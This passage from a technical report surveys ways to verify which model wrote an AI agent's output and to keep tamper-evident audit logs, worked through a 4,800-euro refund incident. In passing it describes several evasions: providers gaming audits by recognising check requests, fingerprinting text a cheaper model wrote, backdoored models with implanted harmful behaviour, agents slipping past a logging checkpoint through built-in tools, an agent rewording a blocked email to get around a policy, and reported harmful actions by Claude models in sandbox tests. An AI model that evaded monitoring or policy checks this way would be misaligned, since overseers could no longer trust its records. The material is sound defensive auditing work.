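Recorded replay takes the model's reply as given. To find out whether the declared model wrote it, somebody has to run that model.

Re-execution is simple for some tools. *reproducible agent trajectory* describes a program of about 120 lines that reruns a coding agent's recorded commands and requires the output to match exactly. The shop could rerun an order lookup this way on a restored copy of the database, but not a live payment.

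Exact comparison is too strict for most hosted models, because an honest server can give different replies to the same request. The verifier can instead run its own copy of the model on the recorded request and reply together, computing the model's scores for every token of the reply in a single pass. Because the model isn't generating a new reply, a small difference at one token doesn't change the text used to score later tokens.

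Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, combine this with a shared random seed. The server picks tokens by adding seeded noise to their scores, as SGLang does, so a verifier with the seed can recreate the noise:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i, \qquad \delta = z_{\hat{t}} - z_{t^*}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $g_i$ is the noise, and $T$ is the temperature. $\hat{t}$ is the token the verifier would have chosen, and $t^*$ is the one in the record. If they are the same, the gap $\delta$ is zero.

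Suppose, as an invented example, that the record has "4800" (treated as one token), but the verifier's totals are 15.30 for "480" and 15.28 for "4800". Rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.02. If the total for "4800" were 9.10, the gap would be 6.20, and the verifier should suspect a different model, input or seed.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, with about a million tokens for each configuration. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between provider and verifier. To judge a provider, the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with results from trusted setups. With false alarms limited to 1%, about 300 tokens were enough to distinguish almost perfectly between a model compressed to 4 bits and an unaltered one. A subtler change, compressing the stored intermediate results to 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000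 tokens to detect.

The method worked less well when the trusted set-ups included different types of processor. For the largest model, the average gap then couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Matching the provider's hardware and software solved this.

The main limitation in the refund case is how little text there is to check. A request to the payment tool may have only 30 tokens, and a slightly altered model often produces more than 95% of the same tokens. The method is good at checking a provider's service over thousands of tokens, but it can seldom determine which model produced one short reply.

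This kind of check is useful for catching honest mistakes as well as cheating. Karvonen and colleagues cite a fault at Anthropic that kept the model from choosing the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks. They also cite tests of the model Kimi K2 in which the tool calls from some hosting companies' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to those from a reference version.

The provider does no extra work, and the verifier needs only one pass per reply, which is often three to five times faster than generating the text. Zhou argues that re-execution takes at least as much computing as the original work, so a fully checked system can use at most half its computing for useful work. That limit is too low if computing is measured in machine time, because a check three to five times faster than generation would leave 75% to 83% for useful work.

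### Fingerprints from inside the model

If the provider cooperates, the verifier can compare the model's internal numbers, which contain much more information than the text. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider save the 128 largest values from the model's last layer once every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. The provider encodes their positions and sizes as a polynomial of 258 bytes, compared with about 262 kilobytes for the full set of values.

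The verifier recomputes the values in one pass and compares them with the fingerprint. Each value has an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives the finer digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average.

| Test | Differing exponents, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Honest runs on different processors and software | At most 28 |
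| Limit for passing | 38 |
| Hidden extra instructions in the prompt | At least 67 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed changes, but they chose the limits after looking at the errors in the same experiments, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems. Creating a fingerprint takes 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking one takes 81 milliseconds. An earlier cryptographic proof took 986 seconds to create and 803 seconds to check.

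*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used the method while training a model on computers that its organisers didn't control. The verifier could check work up to 100 times faster than the computers produced it. It could also check a random sample, and because the computers' owners didn't know which outputs it would check, they had a reason to be honest about all of them.

A fingerprint shows that the declared model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider could let a cheap model write "4,800", run the finished reply through the declared model, and submit a valid fingerprint. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Karvonen and colleagues' fingerprint method has the same limitation but is more compact. In their hardest test, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to reach an accuracy for which TOPLOC needed 32.

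### Exact recomputation and closed models

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, June 2026) showed that a verifier can often check a model's output without allowing for rounding differences. Batch-invariant servers make the batch size irrelevant, but Cankaya lets it vary and has the provider record it as one extra whole number each time the model runs. If the verifier also knows the hardware, software versions, weights and how the provider divided the model among processors, the recomputed numbers match the originals to the last bit.

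The exception was a set of routines, used for some compressed models, whose parallel additions finish in an unpredictable order. The verifier doesn't need the same hardware. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced the calculations of several NVIDIA chips, including a complete pass through a 4-billion-parameter model.

Exact recomputation could help check a single refund, because it gives a pass or a fail instead of an average. If the shop ran its own model and had recorded the batch sizes, an investigator could recompute the exact scores the model gave "480" and "4800" when it chose between them.

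All these methods require the model's weights, so the provider of a closed model can use them on its own traffic but its customers can't. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) instead has the provider publish a cryptographic commitment to its model. An auditor sends requests that look like ordinary ones, then asks the provider to prove how far its scores were from those of the committed model. The proof doesn't reveal the weights, and the system slows the service by about 1%.

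The provider has to prove only a small sample of its replies. In one example, the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check detects just 1% of the false replies:

$$N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.1 \times 0.01)} \approx 3{,}000$$

About 3,000 audited requests then give a 95% chance of catching it. This works against a provider that cheats to save money, because it has to cheat often. Guo and colleagues exclude attackers who would pay extra to serve a different model, so someone who tampers with a single large refund is outside the method's scope.

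Without any cooperation, a customer can only compare patterns in the answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) repeatedly sends prompts such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100", because models differ in which answers they give most often. It cites an earlier finding that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the official weights. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) looks for substitution in the reasoning summaries that some models provide. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected 92.5% of swaps between Qwen models on average, but 69% in the worst case. Such tests can cast doubt on a service in general, but not on the particular reply that caused the refund.

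An investigator also needs the full input. According to Bernstein's documentation, a provider may shorten a long conversation on its own servers, so the model may process different text from what the program sent. Bernstein logs each change it can observe and records when it has no way to observe them.

### What 100 passed checks prove

Zhou's bounded divergence theorem applies the bound for matching runs to undetected substitution. If a verifier reruns $n$ random requests on the declared model and every result is similar enough to the record, the share of all requests on which the two would differ is, at significance level $\alpha$, at most

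$$\epsilon \leq 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

With 100 passed checks and $\alpha$ = 0.05, the limit is about 3%. If the shop's agents handle 1,000 refunds a day, a substituted model could still behave differently on about 30 of them.

The mathematics is standard, but the theorem's conclusion can fail if its assumptions don't hold. One assumption is that the verifier runs the declared model. If the shop resends its requests to a provider that has switched all its customers to a cheaper model, that model produces both the original outputs and the comparison outputs, so every check may pass.

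The checks also have to be random and unannounced, because a provider that recognises them can use the declared model for the checks and another for everything else. The formula would still give 3% when the true figure was 100%. Karvonen and colleagues warn of this with checks at temperature 0, which a provider can easily tell apart from ordinary requests. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) closes a similar loophole by making the provider commit to a fingerprint of each reply before the verifier chooses what to inspect. A verifier with its own copy of the model can also draw checks from refunds the agents have already processed, since the provider can no longer improve those replies.

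The theorem limits how often replies fail the comparison, but a reply can pass and still do harm. "Refund 480 euros" and "Refund 4800 euros" score 59% on CharMatch, so the shop's overpayment would pass at Zhou's 10% threshold for prose.

A strict comparison has the opposite problem. If an honest model fails 1% of checks because of rounding, the chance of at least one failure in 100 checks is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

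The verifier would usually not get the unbroken series that the theorem requires, so it would need a version of the bound that allows for some failures.

Zhou tested the approach on open models that had received extra training to implant hidden harmful behaviour. Ten checks detected about 99% of them. The altered models were easy to catch because their replies had an average similarity of only 0.057 to those of the originals, lower than the 0.114 between entirely different models. Zhou accepts that a more careful attacker might produce a stealthier model.

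Finally, the recorded input has to be genuine. Otherwise, a compromised agent could invent a request that makes its output look reasonable. In Zhou's design, the sender signs a hash of the input, so the receiving agent can't change the input unnoticed.

### One unverifiable agent in a chain

Suppose the clerk's request goes to instance 17, then to a currency agent, and then to a payment agent. The currency agent uses a model whose output nobody can check by re-execution. It sends the figure of 4,800 euros to the payment agent, which pays that amount. Re-execution can confirm that the payment agent handled its input correctly, but not that the input came from the currency agent's declared model.

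Zhou's chain verifiability theorem generalises this. Number the agents $v_1$ to $v_n$, starting after the human principal $v_0$, and let $k$ be the position of the first agent with no commitment to reproducibility:

$$k = \min\{j \geq 1 : v_j \text{ makes no reproducibility commitment}\}$$

If $k < n$, nobody can verify that the output of any later agent results from a legitimate chain of computation starting with the principal, even if every later agent is perfectly reproducible. This is because the unverifiable agent could have run any model, and each later agent builds on whatever it received. In the example $k$ is 2, so the problem affects the payment agent.

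Storing the currency agent's output makes the result less limiting in practice but doesn't refute it. The stored 4,800 becomes a fixed input, so an investigator can still replay the payment agent's program and test its model. If the currency agent signed its output, the investigator also knows whose key signed the number. The investigator can then narrow the fault down to the currency agent or something before it, but can't determine whether the declared model produced the 4,800 or someone inserted it.

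If the output isn't stored, the damage is greater. Zhou points out that one missing record breaks the chain in a similar way, because nobody can re-execute an agent without its input.

Zhou recommends putting the more reproducible models in the middle of a chain and the less reproducible ones at the end. Where that isn't possible, the chain needs a checkpoint after the unverifiable agent, such as human approval, trusted hardware or a second execution. The refund can be checked more simply, because the theorem concerns where a number came from, not whether it is right. A few lines of code can recompute the currency conversion from the recorded amount and exchange rate, and would have caught the 4,800 whichever model had written it.

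## Recording both properties in software that calls a model

Replay and re-execution depend on a record from the live run, so the shop has to decide how its refund agents will write one. A common method is a wrapper, which is code that every model call and tool call must pass through. The wrapper is best placed in a separate program, here called the recorder, with its own machine and signing key.

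### The wrapper step by step

1. Identify the caller. The recorder verifies the credential on the connection, then takes the instance's name from the certificate and the principal from the delegation token. It ignores names in the model's text, because a customer's email can contain "I am the manager" and the model can repeat it.
2. Record the settings actually sent. The recorder reads them from the outgoing request, because a configuration file can list a temperature that the program never sends. It then writes a short "started" entry.
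3. Make the call.
4. Store the raw response and the model name it contains, before any code interprets the response.
5. Set the determinism flag by a fixed rule.
6. Sign the entry.
7. Append it to the log.

In simplified Python:

```python
def recorded_call(connection, labels, request):
    entry = identity_from(verify(connection))       # 1. instance, principal
    sent = to_bytes(request)                        # 2. exactly what will leave
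    entry.update(labels)                            #    session, call, step, attempt
    entry.update(manifest_hash=hash_current_tools(),
                 model_requested=model_in(sent), settings=settings_in(sent),
                 input_hash=store(sent), status="started")
    sign_and_append(entry)                          #    no entry, no call

    raw, status = send(sent)                        # 3. a timeout is a status too
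    entry.update(status=status, output_hash=store(raw),
                 model_returned=model_in(raw))      # 4. before any parsing
    entry.update(action=parse(raw))
    entry.update(flag=determinism_flag(entry))      # 5.
    sign_and_append(entry)                          # 6 and 7.
    return raw

def sign_and_append(entry):
    with log.lock:
        record = {**entry, "sequence": log.next_number(),
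                  "time": now(), "previous": log.last_hash()}
        record["signature"] = sign(canonical(record))
        log.write(record)
```

The `store` function encrypts the bytes, saves them outside the log together with a random number, and returns a hash of both. Because 40 instances share the log, the lock is needed to keep two entries from having the same predecessor. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) also lets only one process write at a time. It tags calls that ran in parallel so that readers don't mistake the order of their entries for cause and effect.

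The wrapper also needs to add a log entry whenever the agent's program shortens a long conversation. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording which identifiers and fixed instructions the program kept or dropped, with a hash of the full transcript. If the program dropped the instruction "ask the clerk to confirm any refund above 1,000 euros", the entry would show when that happened.

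### A rule for the flag

```python
def determinism_flag(entry):
    if entry.step in REVIEWED_CODE:              # e.g. converting euros to cents
        return flag("expected to repeat", basis="declared")
    if has_proof_of_repeatable_mode(entry):      # e.g. batch-invariant server
        return flag("expected to repeat", basis="enforced")
    test = latest_test(entry.step, entry.model_returned,
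                       entry.manifest_hash, entry.settings)
    if test is None or test.age_in_days > 30:
        return flag("unknown")
    if test.upper_bound <= 0.01:
        return flag("expected to repeat", basis="measured", evidence=test)
    if test.differences > 0:
        return flag("not expected to repeat", basis="measured", evidence=test)
    return flag("unknown", basis="measured", evidence=test)
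```

Temperature appears only as one of the settings that have to match the test. If the provider returns a new model name or someone adds a tool, the rule finds no matching test and the flag becomes "unknown" without anyone having to remember to change it. (This covers edits to the standing instructions only if the shop includes them in the manifest.)

Another operator might reasonably choose limits other than 30 days and 1%. With these limits, eight matching runs give "unknown", while one difference in 300 runs gives "not expected to repeat" because the upper bound is then about 1.6%. The second result is strict, but readers can disagree based on the attached evidence.

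### One complete record

This entry is for the model call that requested the 4,800-euro payment. The values are invented and the hashes shortened.

```json
{
  "sequence": 88213,
  "time": "2026-11-10T13:03:07Z",
  "status": "answered",
  "session": "s-0417",
  "call": "c-5512",
  "step": "choose-refund",
  "attempt": 1,
  "instance": "spiffe://shop.example/refund/de/17",
  "credential_hash": "5d07...",
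  "principal": "clerk-112@shop.example",
  "manifest_hash": "9a41...",
  "model_requested": "example-model-2026-08-01",
  "model_returned": "example-model-2026-08-01",
  "settings": {"temperature": "not sent", "seed": "not sent",
               "max_tokens": 1024},
  "input_hash": "c3e8...",
  "output_hash": "71bf...",
  "action": {"parse": "ok", "tool": "create_refund",
             "order": "1001", "amount_cents": 480000},
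  "flag": {
    "scope": "this model call",
    "value": "expected to repeat",
    "basis": "measured: 300 refund requests run twice, no differences",
    "conditions": "same model name, tools and settings; batch unknown",
    "comparison": "tool, order and amount",
    "date": "2026-11-08"
  },
  "previous": "e2a6...",
  "signature": "b94d..."
}
```

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| `sequence`, `time` | When did the recorder write this, and after which entry? |
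| `status`, `call`, `attempt` | Did the call finish, and was it a retry? |
| `session`, `step` | Which conversation and which part of the job did it belong to? |
| `instance`, `credential_hash` | Which of the 40 agents made the call, and with which credential? |
| `principal` | On whose authority? |
| `manifest_hash` | Did the agent have the approved tools at that moment? |
| `model_requested`, `model_returned` | Which model did the program ask for, and which did the provider name in its reply? |
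| `settings` | What would a rerun have to copy? |
| `input_hash`, `output_hash` | Is the text that the shop now produces the text from the call? |
| `action` | What did the program think the model had asked for? |
| `flag` | Would a rerun probably give the same action, and how does the operator know? |
| `previous` | Has anyone changed or removed an earlier entry? |
| `signature` | Which recorder's key vouched for this entry? |

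The payment tool's call gets a separate entry with most of the same fields. If that entry has 480,000 cents and this one has 48,000, the error was introduced between the two calls.

Separate fields are also much easier to search than free text. Bindschaedler and colleagues searched invented agent logs for safety-check decisions and delegations. When they searched structured fields, every result was relevant. When they searched unstructured text, only 1.3% of the results for safety checks and 7.7% of those for delegations were relevant.

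### How a hash chain exposes a change

Suppose someone at the shop edits entry 88,213 so that 480,000 cents becomes 48,000. The entry's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the `previous` field of entry 88,214. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple checker for such a log. The first entry has the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash. Starting from that entry, the checker recomputes every hash and reports how many entries it checked and where the first mismatch is.

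A chain alone doesn't expose two kinds of tampering. The newest entry has no successor, so cutting entries off the end leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. An operator who controls the recorder can also edit entry 88,213, then recompute and sign every later entry. In Zhou's benchmark, signing and storing an entry takes 0.448 milliseconds, so at that speed an operator could rebuild 100,000 entries in about 45 seconds.

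The remedy is to give an outsider something the operator can't take back. With an anchor, the operator regularly deposits the latest hash with someone else, so a rewritten chain won't match it. With a second signer, the payment company also signs the entry for each payment request, and the shop can't produce that signature for a different amount. But the payment company can vouch only for the request it received, so the entry for the model call still needs an anchor.

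Anchoring leaves new records open to rewriting until the next deposit. If the shop anchors every hour on the hour, someone could rewrite the record of the 14:03 refund until 15:00. Anchoring more often shortens this period but costs more.

Bindschaedler and colleagues reduce the cost with a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one root hash is left. Let $M_t$ be the root for batch $t$. The system anchors

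$$R_t = H(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1})$$

so each anchor also depends on all the earlier ones, and a missing batch leaves a visible gap. To prove that one entry belongs to a batch of 100, the shop needs to show about seven hashes and none of the other 99 entries. They put only the 32-byte anchors and links between them on a public blockchain. Their estimate, from 100 transactions on a test network, is $2.30 for 100,000 entries in batches of 100, or about a quarter of a cent per anchor.

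Most operators don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves recommend write-once storage for a company's internal audits, and suggest that a timestamping service or a public transparency log may be better for two companies that already agree on an auditor. They see a case for a blockchain when the parties have no intermediary that both trust. The shop and its payment company already have a contract, so they could exchange hashes instead.

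An anchor proves that the shop committed to something at a certain time, but the shop must still keep the entries and produce them. Neither an anchor nor a chain can reveal a call that never reached the recorder, so Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their design's goals. For refunds, the shop can compare the log with the payment company's list of payments to find any payment without an entry.

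### Four ways the record can go wrong

An agent that can write to its own log can falsify it, and the false entries will have valid signatures. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, therefore puts the log on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. The log was still incomplete in tests with two agent programs, because the model used their built-in command-line, file and web tools and never went through the outside checkpoint. The shop has to switch off such tools. It can also give the payment credential only to the recorder, so that an agent that bypasses the recorder can't pay anyone.

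A log that keeps one row per call and updates it after each retry can hide a duplicate payment. If a payment times out but still goes through, and the retry also succeeds, the row shows one payment although the customer has received two. Each attempt needs its own entry, with the same call number and a new attempt number. Many libraries retry failed requests automatically, so the shop should turn that off or place the recorder where it can capture every attempt.

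Nian and colleagues give a related example. An agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent changes the text, and a human approves the second version. If the log has only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether it was a routine message or an attempt to get around the policy.

A parser's mistake can also look like the model's decision, as the default decisions did in Khatchadourian's first study. A refund program that drops the decimal comma would turn "480,0" into 4,800. The record should include both the raw reply and the parsed action, plus a `parse` field that shows whether the result was clean, a failure or a default. The program should pay only if the result is clean.

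Finally, the log may be unavailable when a payment is due. *Tier-1 Audit Log Processing and Security Proposals*, a design note on GitHub, describes the trade-off. If a program waits for each log entry to go through, it detects failures immediately, but its users have to wait too. It can instead continue and save entries locally until the log is available again, but a crash or an intruder may destroy them before then.

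Whether to wait for the log depends on the action. An order lookup can go ahead with only a local copy of its entry. A payment such as a refund should wait until the log has its "started" entry, because a ten-minute delay does little harm. If the log then fails after the payment, the "started" entry will have no matching result, so an investigator will at least know to ask the payment company what happened. For an agent that handles emergency calls, waiting could be more dangerous than acting without the entry.

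### What existing trace formats can express

Many companies already trace their software with OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard. A trace consists of spans, which are timed records of single operations such as a model call. OpenTelemetry's conventions for naming the fields of generative AI spans are still changing, and they now have their own repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) dates the move to June 2026 and reports that on 21 August the conventions still had the status "Development", with no official release. The field names below come from the pages published before the move, so a log should include the version of the conventions it follows.

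OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers the conditions of a model call well. It has fields for temperature, seed and other sampling settings. It also has separate fields for the model requested and the model that produced the response, which is useful when the requested name is an alias. It describes a seed as making the same result only "more likely". Tool arguments and results are optional, and programs should leave out prompts and responses unless the developer asks for them.

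The record of identity is weaker. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, but the program fills them in as plain text, with no credential or signature to verify them.

NVIDIA's *Agent Tracing* describes the trace format of Dynamo, its software for serving models. The agent's program sends a session number and a "trajectory" number, which identifies one chain of reasoning and tool calls. It can also send the number of the parent trajectory. Dynamo records these with the model's name, the length of the reply, and the names of any tools the model requested. By design, it omits the tools' arguments, so a refund of 480 euros and one of 4,800 look the same in the trace. The documentation describes the output as "best-effort profiling data, not an audit log", and Dynamo writes it to a temporary folder by default.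 A separate audit feature can save the full content, which the shop could match to the trace by request number.

Dynamo's records also contain a block called `replay`, which holds the input's length and hashes of parts of the input. Engineers use it to simulate the same pattern of requests and test how a server copes with the load. It does not reproduce the model's answers, though an investigator could easily think it does.

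| | OpenTelemetry conventions | NVIDIA Dynamo trace |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted | Identifier, name and version, unproven | Session and trajectory numbers, unproven |
| On whose authority | No dedicated field | No field |
| Settings for a rerun | Temperature, seed and others | Not in the published example |
| Tool arguments | Optional | Only through the separate audit feature |
| Determinism flag | None | None |
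| Protection against changes | None | None |

Neither format can express identity binding or a determinism flag as it stands. OpenTelemetry comes closer because it records many of the conditions needed for a determinism flag. The shop could add its own fields, and *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests sending audit records through existing tracing systems as spans. But tracing systems often keep only a sample of spans to save space, so audit records need a route that keeps every record.

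Zhou studied 10,796 OpenTelemetry traces from an NVIDIA research assistant and criticised them for having no protection against changes, no verified identities, and full copies of inputs and outputs. The first two criticisms still apply to OpenTelemetry's conventions, but the third doesn't apply to their default, which leaves out inputs and outputs.

### Zhou's ledger and the cost of recording

Zhou's alternative is a ledger with one record for each exchange between two agents, or between an agent and a person. Each record has a number and a time, and identifies the sender and the receiver. It also contains the seed, the model version, and hashes of both parties' certificates, the input, the output, the tools and the previous record. The last of these hashes links the records into a chain. Both parties sign each record, so neither can later alter it without the other's key.

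This format covers identity well. For determinism, the record has a seed and the agent's certificate has a general commitment, but neither has a determinism flag for individual steps. The record also has no field for the temperature or other sampling settings.

The basic version has a central operator. Zhou claims that no party can delete or reorder records undetected, but also assumes that this operator will not omit or reorder them. To relax that assumption, Zhou suggests having several operators approve each entry, using a public log that outsiders monitor, or anchoring the ledger on a blockchain.

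Zhou measured the overhead in a group of five agents that used real Claude models. Each run made seven tool calls and took about 60 seconds. Certificates, checks and the ledger took 10 milliseconds of each run, or less than 0.02%, and writing to the ledger accounted for 91% of this overhead. There were no false alarms in 90 runs, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.3% per run. Checking a ledger of 100,000 records took 3.46 seconds.

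| System | Added time | Storage per entry |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou's ledger | About 1.3 ms per entry in the five-agent test | About 250 bytes |
| Agent Flight Recorder | 0.048 ms per event (median) | 512 bytes |
| Aegis, tested by Nian and colleagues | 8.3 ms per tool call (median) | Not reported |

The times cover different work. Aegis, which checks tool calls before they run, has the longest time because that time includes a network request, a scan for attacks and a policy check. All three times are negligible next to a model call that takes seconds.

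The records also take little storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* estimates that, at 512 bytes per event, a run with a thousand events needs about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day need about half a terabyte. The refund record above is larger, at about 1.5 kilobytes with full hashes. With 1,000 refunds a day, 10 calls per refund and two entries per call, the shop would need at most 30 megabytes a day.

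The full text takes more room because an agent resends the conversation with every call. If each of 10 calls adds 4 kilobytes, saving every input in full takes 220 kilobytes per refund, while saving only the new text from each call takes 40. Saving only the new text is better, as long as the recorder also hashes each complete input.

### Evidence from *Auditable Agents*

In an April 2026 paper, Nian and colleagues list five things an auditor needs to know to reach a defensible verdict on an agent's action: what happened, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They also distinguish how many actions a log covers from how much it preserves about each. Dynamo's trace would do well on the first measure and badly on the second, since it can include every tool call but omits the arguments.

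Their evidence comes from three tests. In the first, a scanner looked for security flaws in six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. It reported 617 and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. Nian and colleagues argue that software with such flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

This evidence is indirect, and 617 is not a count of confirmed flaws. Only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When a later version scanned another project, OpenClaw, it reported 680 findings and then classified 615 of them as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its plugins broad access.

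The second test is more useful to someone building a recorder. Aegis blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). It added no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of 1,000 consecutive calls. It also produced signed, hash-chained records that identified the program that made each call, but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

In the third test, Nian and colleagues tried to identify which agent had written each part of a text when the logs were missing. Their method hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words as the model writes. It attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly in groups of four to six agents. When they removed all identifiers, agent-level attribution fell to between 21% and 25%, while other methods reached at most about 4%. That is too low to blame a particular agent for a refund. The shop also couldn't use the method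 with a hosted model unless the provider added the signal.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they built all three tools themselves and never ran a complete audit on one system. The tests show that good records are practical to keep, but not that an auditor could reach a sound verdict with them. Regardless of the tests, signing an old log can't show that nobody changed it before it was signed.

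They also propose an "Auditability Card", on which a developer states which actions and phases the system records, which rules an auditor can check, how far responsibility can be traced, what protects the log, and what happens if the log is missing. In their own card for Aegis, they acknowledge that it has no way to recover missing logs. The card has no entry for a determinism flag, but one could easily be added.

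### Storing the text or only its hash

Refund conversations contain names, addresses and sometimes bank details, which is a good reason to store as little of them as possible. Zhou's ledger stores only hashes of the text. During an investigation, the parties produce the original text, and anyone can check it against the hash.

This works only if the parties still have the text, because a hash can confirm a document but can't recreate it. A company under investigation may benefit from losing the original. An auditor also can't use hashed amounts to check a limit of 2,000 euros a day per instance, so the refund record has the order number and the amount in plain form.

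A plain hash can also let an outsider recover the text that was hashed. Someone who knows the format of a payment request and everything in it except the amount has only a million possible amounts to try, in cents, up to 10,000 euros. A laptop can hash all the possible requests in seconds and find the one that matches. The random number that `store` adds to the text prevents this if it is long and stays secret.

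For most agents that handle money, it is best to keep hashes and a few plain fields in the log and store the encrypted text elsewhere. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage, with references in the trace, for live systems with sensitive data. Bindschaedler and colleagues give every entry its own key, computed from a batch key, so an auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand can receive just three keys. But if a court orders the shop to hand over a batch key, whoever receives it can read everything in that batch.

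The records omit the model's reasoning because its form varies between models, logging it raises privacy concerns, and some providers' contracts may forbid it.

A customer may have a legal right to have personal data deleted, which seems to conflict with a log that nobody may change. Kodathala solves this by deleting the encrypted text but keeping the log entry. The chain still verifies because it depends only on the entry. With the keys that Bindschaedler and colleagues use, deleting one entry's key would not be enough, because the operator can recompute that key from the batch key. The shop has to delete the encrypted text, every backup of it, and the random number.

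The shop can therefore keep the log and the text for different periods. It might keep the text for as long as customers can dispute a refund, and the log for longer. If an investigation starts, the shop should suspend deletion for the sessions involved.

If the shop redacts a customer's address in the stored text, the text no longer matches its hash. If the shop hashes each field separately, it can still check the other fields, such as the amount. But rerunning the model on the redacted text isn't a fair test of what it did with the original, because the input is different. To test whether the agent would pay 4,800 euros again, the shop has to keep the exact input, including the address, until it has run the test.

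## What the records settle after an incident

The shop's bookkeeper notices the 4,800-euro refund the next morning. Suppose each of the shop's 40 instances has its own credential, a separate recorder logs every call, and the exact text of recent conversations is still in storage. An investigator can then work backwards from the refund.

### From the payment to the cause

1. The payment company's list has a single refund of 4,800 euros for order 1001, at 14:03. The shop's log has one matching payment call with one attempt, so a retry didn't cause the overpayment. Entry 88,213 is the model call that requested it.
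2. The investigator recomputes the hashes from that entry up to the 15:00 anchor, and they match. Nobody has changed the entry since 15:00, and the payment company's own figure makes an earlier change to the amount unlikely.
3. The entry has instance 17's name, which the recorder took from a verified certificate. The request came from instance 17's program or from somebody who controlled its key.
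4. The principal is clerk 112. The login server's log shows that the clerk's grant covered refunds of any size. The shop requires a manager's approval above 1,000 euros, but there is no record of one, and the payment tool never checked.
5. The manifest hash is the approved one, and the provider returned the model name that the program had asked for. Nobody had added a web browser, and if the provider's naming is honest, nobody had swapped the model.
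6. The stored input matches its hash, and it contains both figures. The clerk asked for 480 euros for one returned chair. The order lookup returned ten chairs, with a total of 4,800. The model's raw reply asks for 4,800, and the program read it correctly, so the mistake began in the model's reply.
7. The determinism flag is "expected to repeat". Two days earlier, the shop had run 300 random refund requests twice each, and the tool, order and amount always matched. A rerun should therefore give 4,800 again, and any other result would need an explanation.

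The investigator sends the stored input to the same model 20 times, using a test account for payments, and gets 4,800 every time. The investigator then changes the order lookup to return one chair for 480 euros, and gets 480 all 20 times. The details of the larger order evidently caused the model's error.

Stopping instance 17 would do little, because the other 39 have the same model, tools and standing instructions and would probably make the same mistake on a partial return. Comparing the refunds in the log with the order totals will show whether they already have. The clerk asked for the right amount. The easiest thing to fix is the payment tool, which should have blocked a payment of 4,800 euros that had no approval.

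### The same case without the identity

How much the shop loses depends on which link is missing.

If all 40 instances shared a token and the log had no instance names, the investigator could still find the conversation by its order number and the problem with partial returns from the reruns. But the shop could no longer show that one of its own instances had sent the request, since anyone with a copy of the token could have sent it. That loss is modest for this fault, but it would be serious if a bad note in one instance's memory had caused the fault, because the shop would have to stop all 40 instances while it searched for the note.

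Without a verified principal, the records show that somebody asked for 480 euros but can't establish that it was clerk 112. The shop can still see that the request was reasonable, but not whether the person who made it was entitled to.

The link to the model and tools matters most for the rerun. Suppose an engineer switched the agents to a cheaper model at 13:00 and back at 15:00, and the log had no model name. The investigator would rerun the request on the approved model, get 480 every time, and probably dismiss the overpayment as a fluke. The shop would have cleared a model that never handled the refund, and the engineer could make the same switch again.

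### The same case without the flag, or with a wrong one

If the flag is missing, a single rerun that gives 4,800 still shows that the fault can recur. But the shop can't draw a conclusion from a clean result of 480, because the fault may be rare or something may have changed since the refund.

Clean reruns can be common even when the problem is serious. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* describes how Anthropic tested models on replicas of scenarios from earlier security incidents. The rate of severely harmful actions had been 82%, and it fell to about 31% to 33% with the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If each run has a 32% chance of going badly, the chance of three clean runs in a row is

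$$(1-0.32)^3 \approx 31\%$$

so an investigator who stopped after three would miss the problem nearly a third of the time.

The shop can instead measure repeatability after the incident, but the result describes the provider's servers at the time of measurement. If the provider has retired the model, the shop can't measure its repeatability.

A wrong flag can be worse than none. Suppose the model overpays on only one partial return in 20, but the program flagged the run "expected to repeat" because the temperature was 0. The rerun will probably give 480. An investigator who trusts the flag will conclude that the approved model couldn't have written 4,800 and start looking for whoever tampered with the model or the log.

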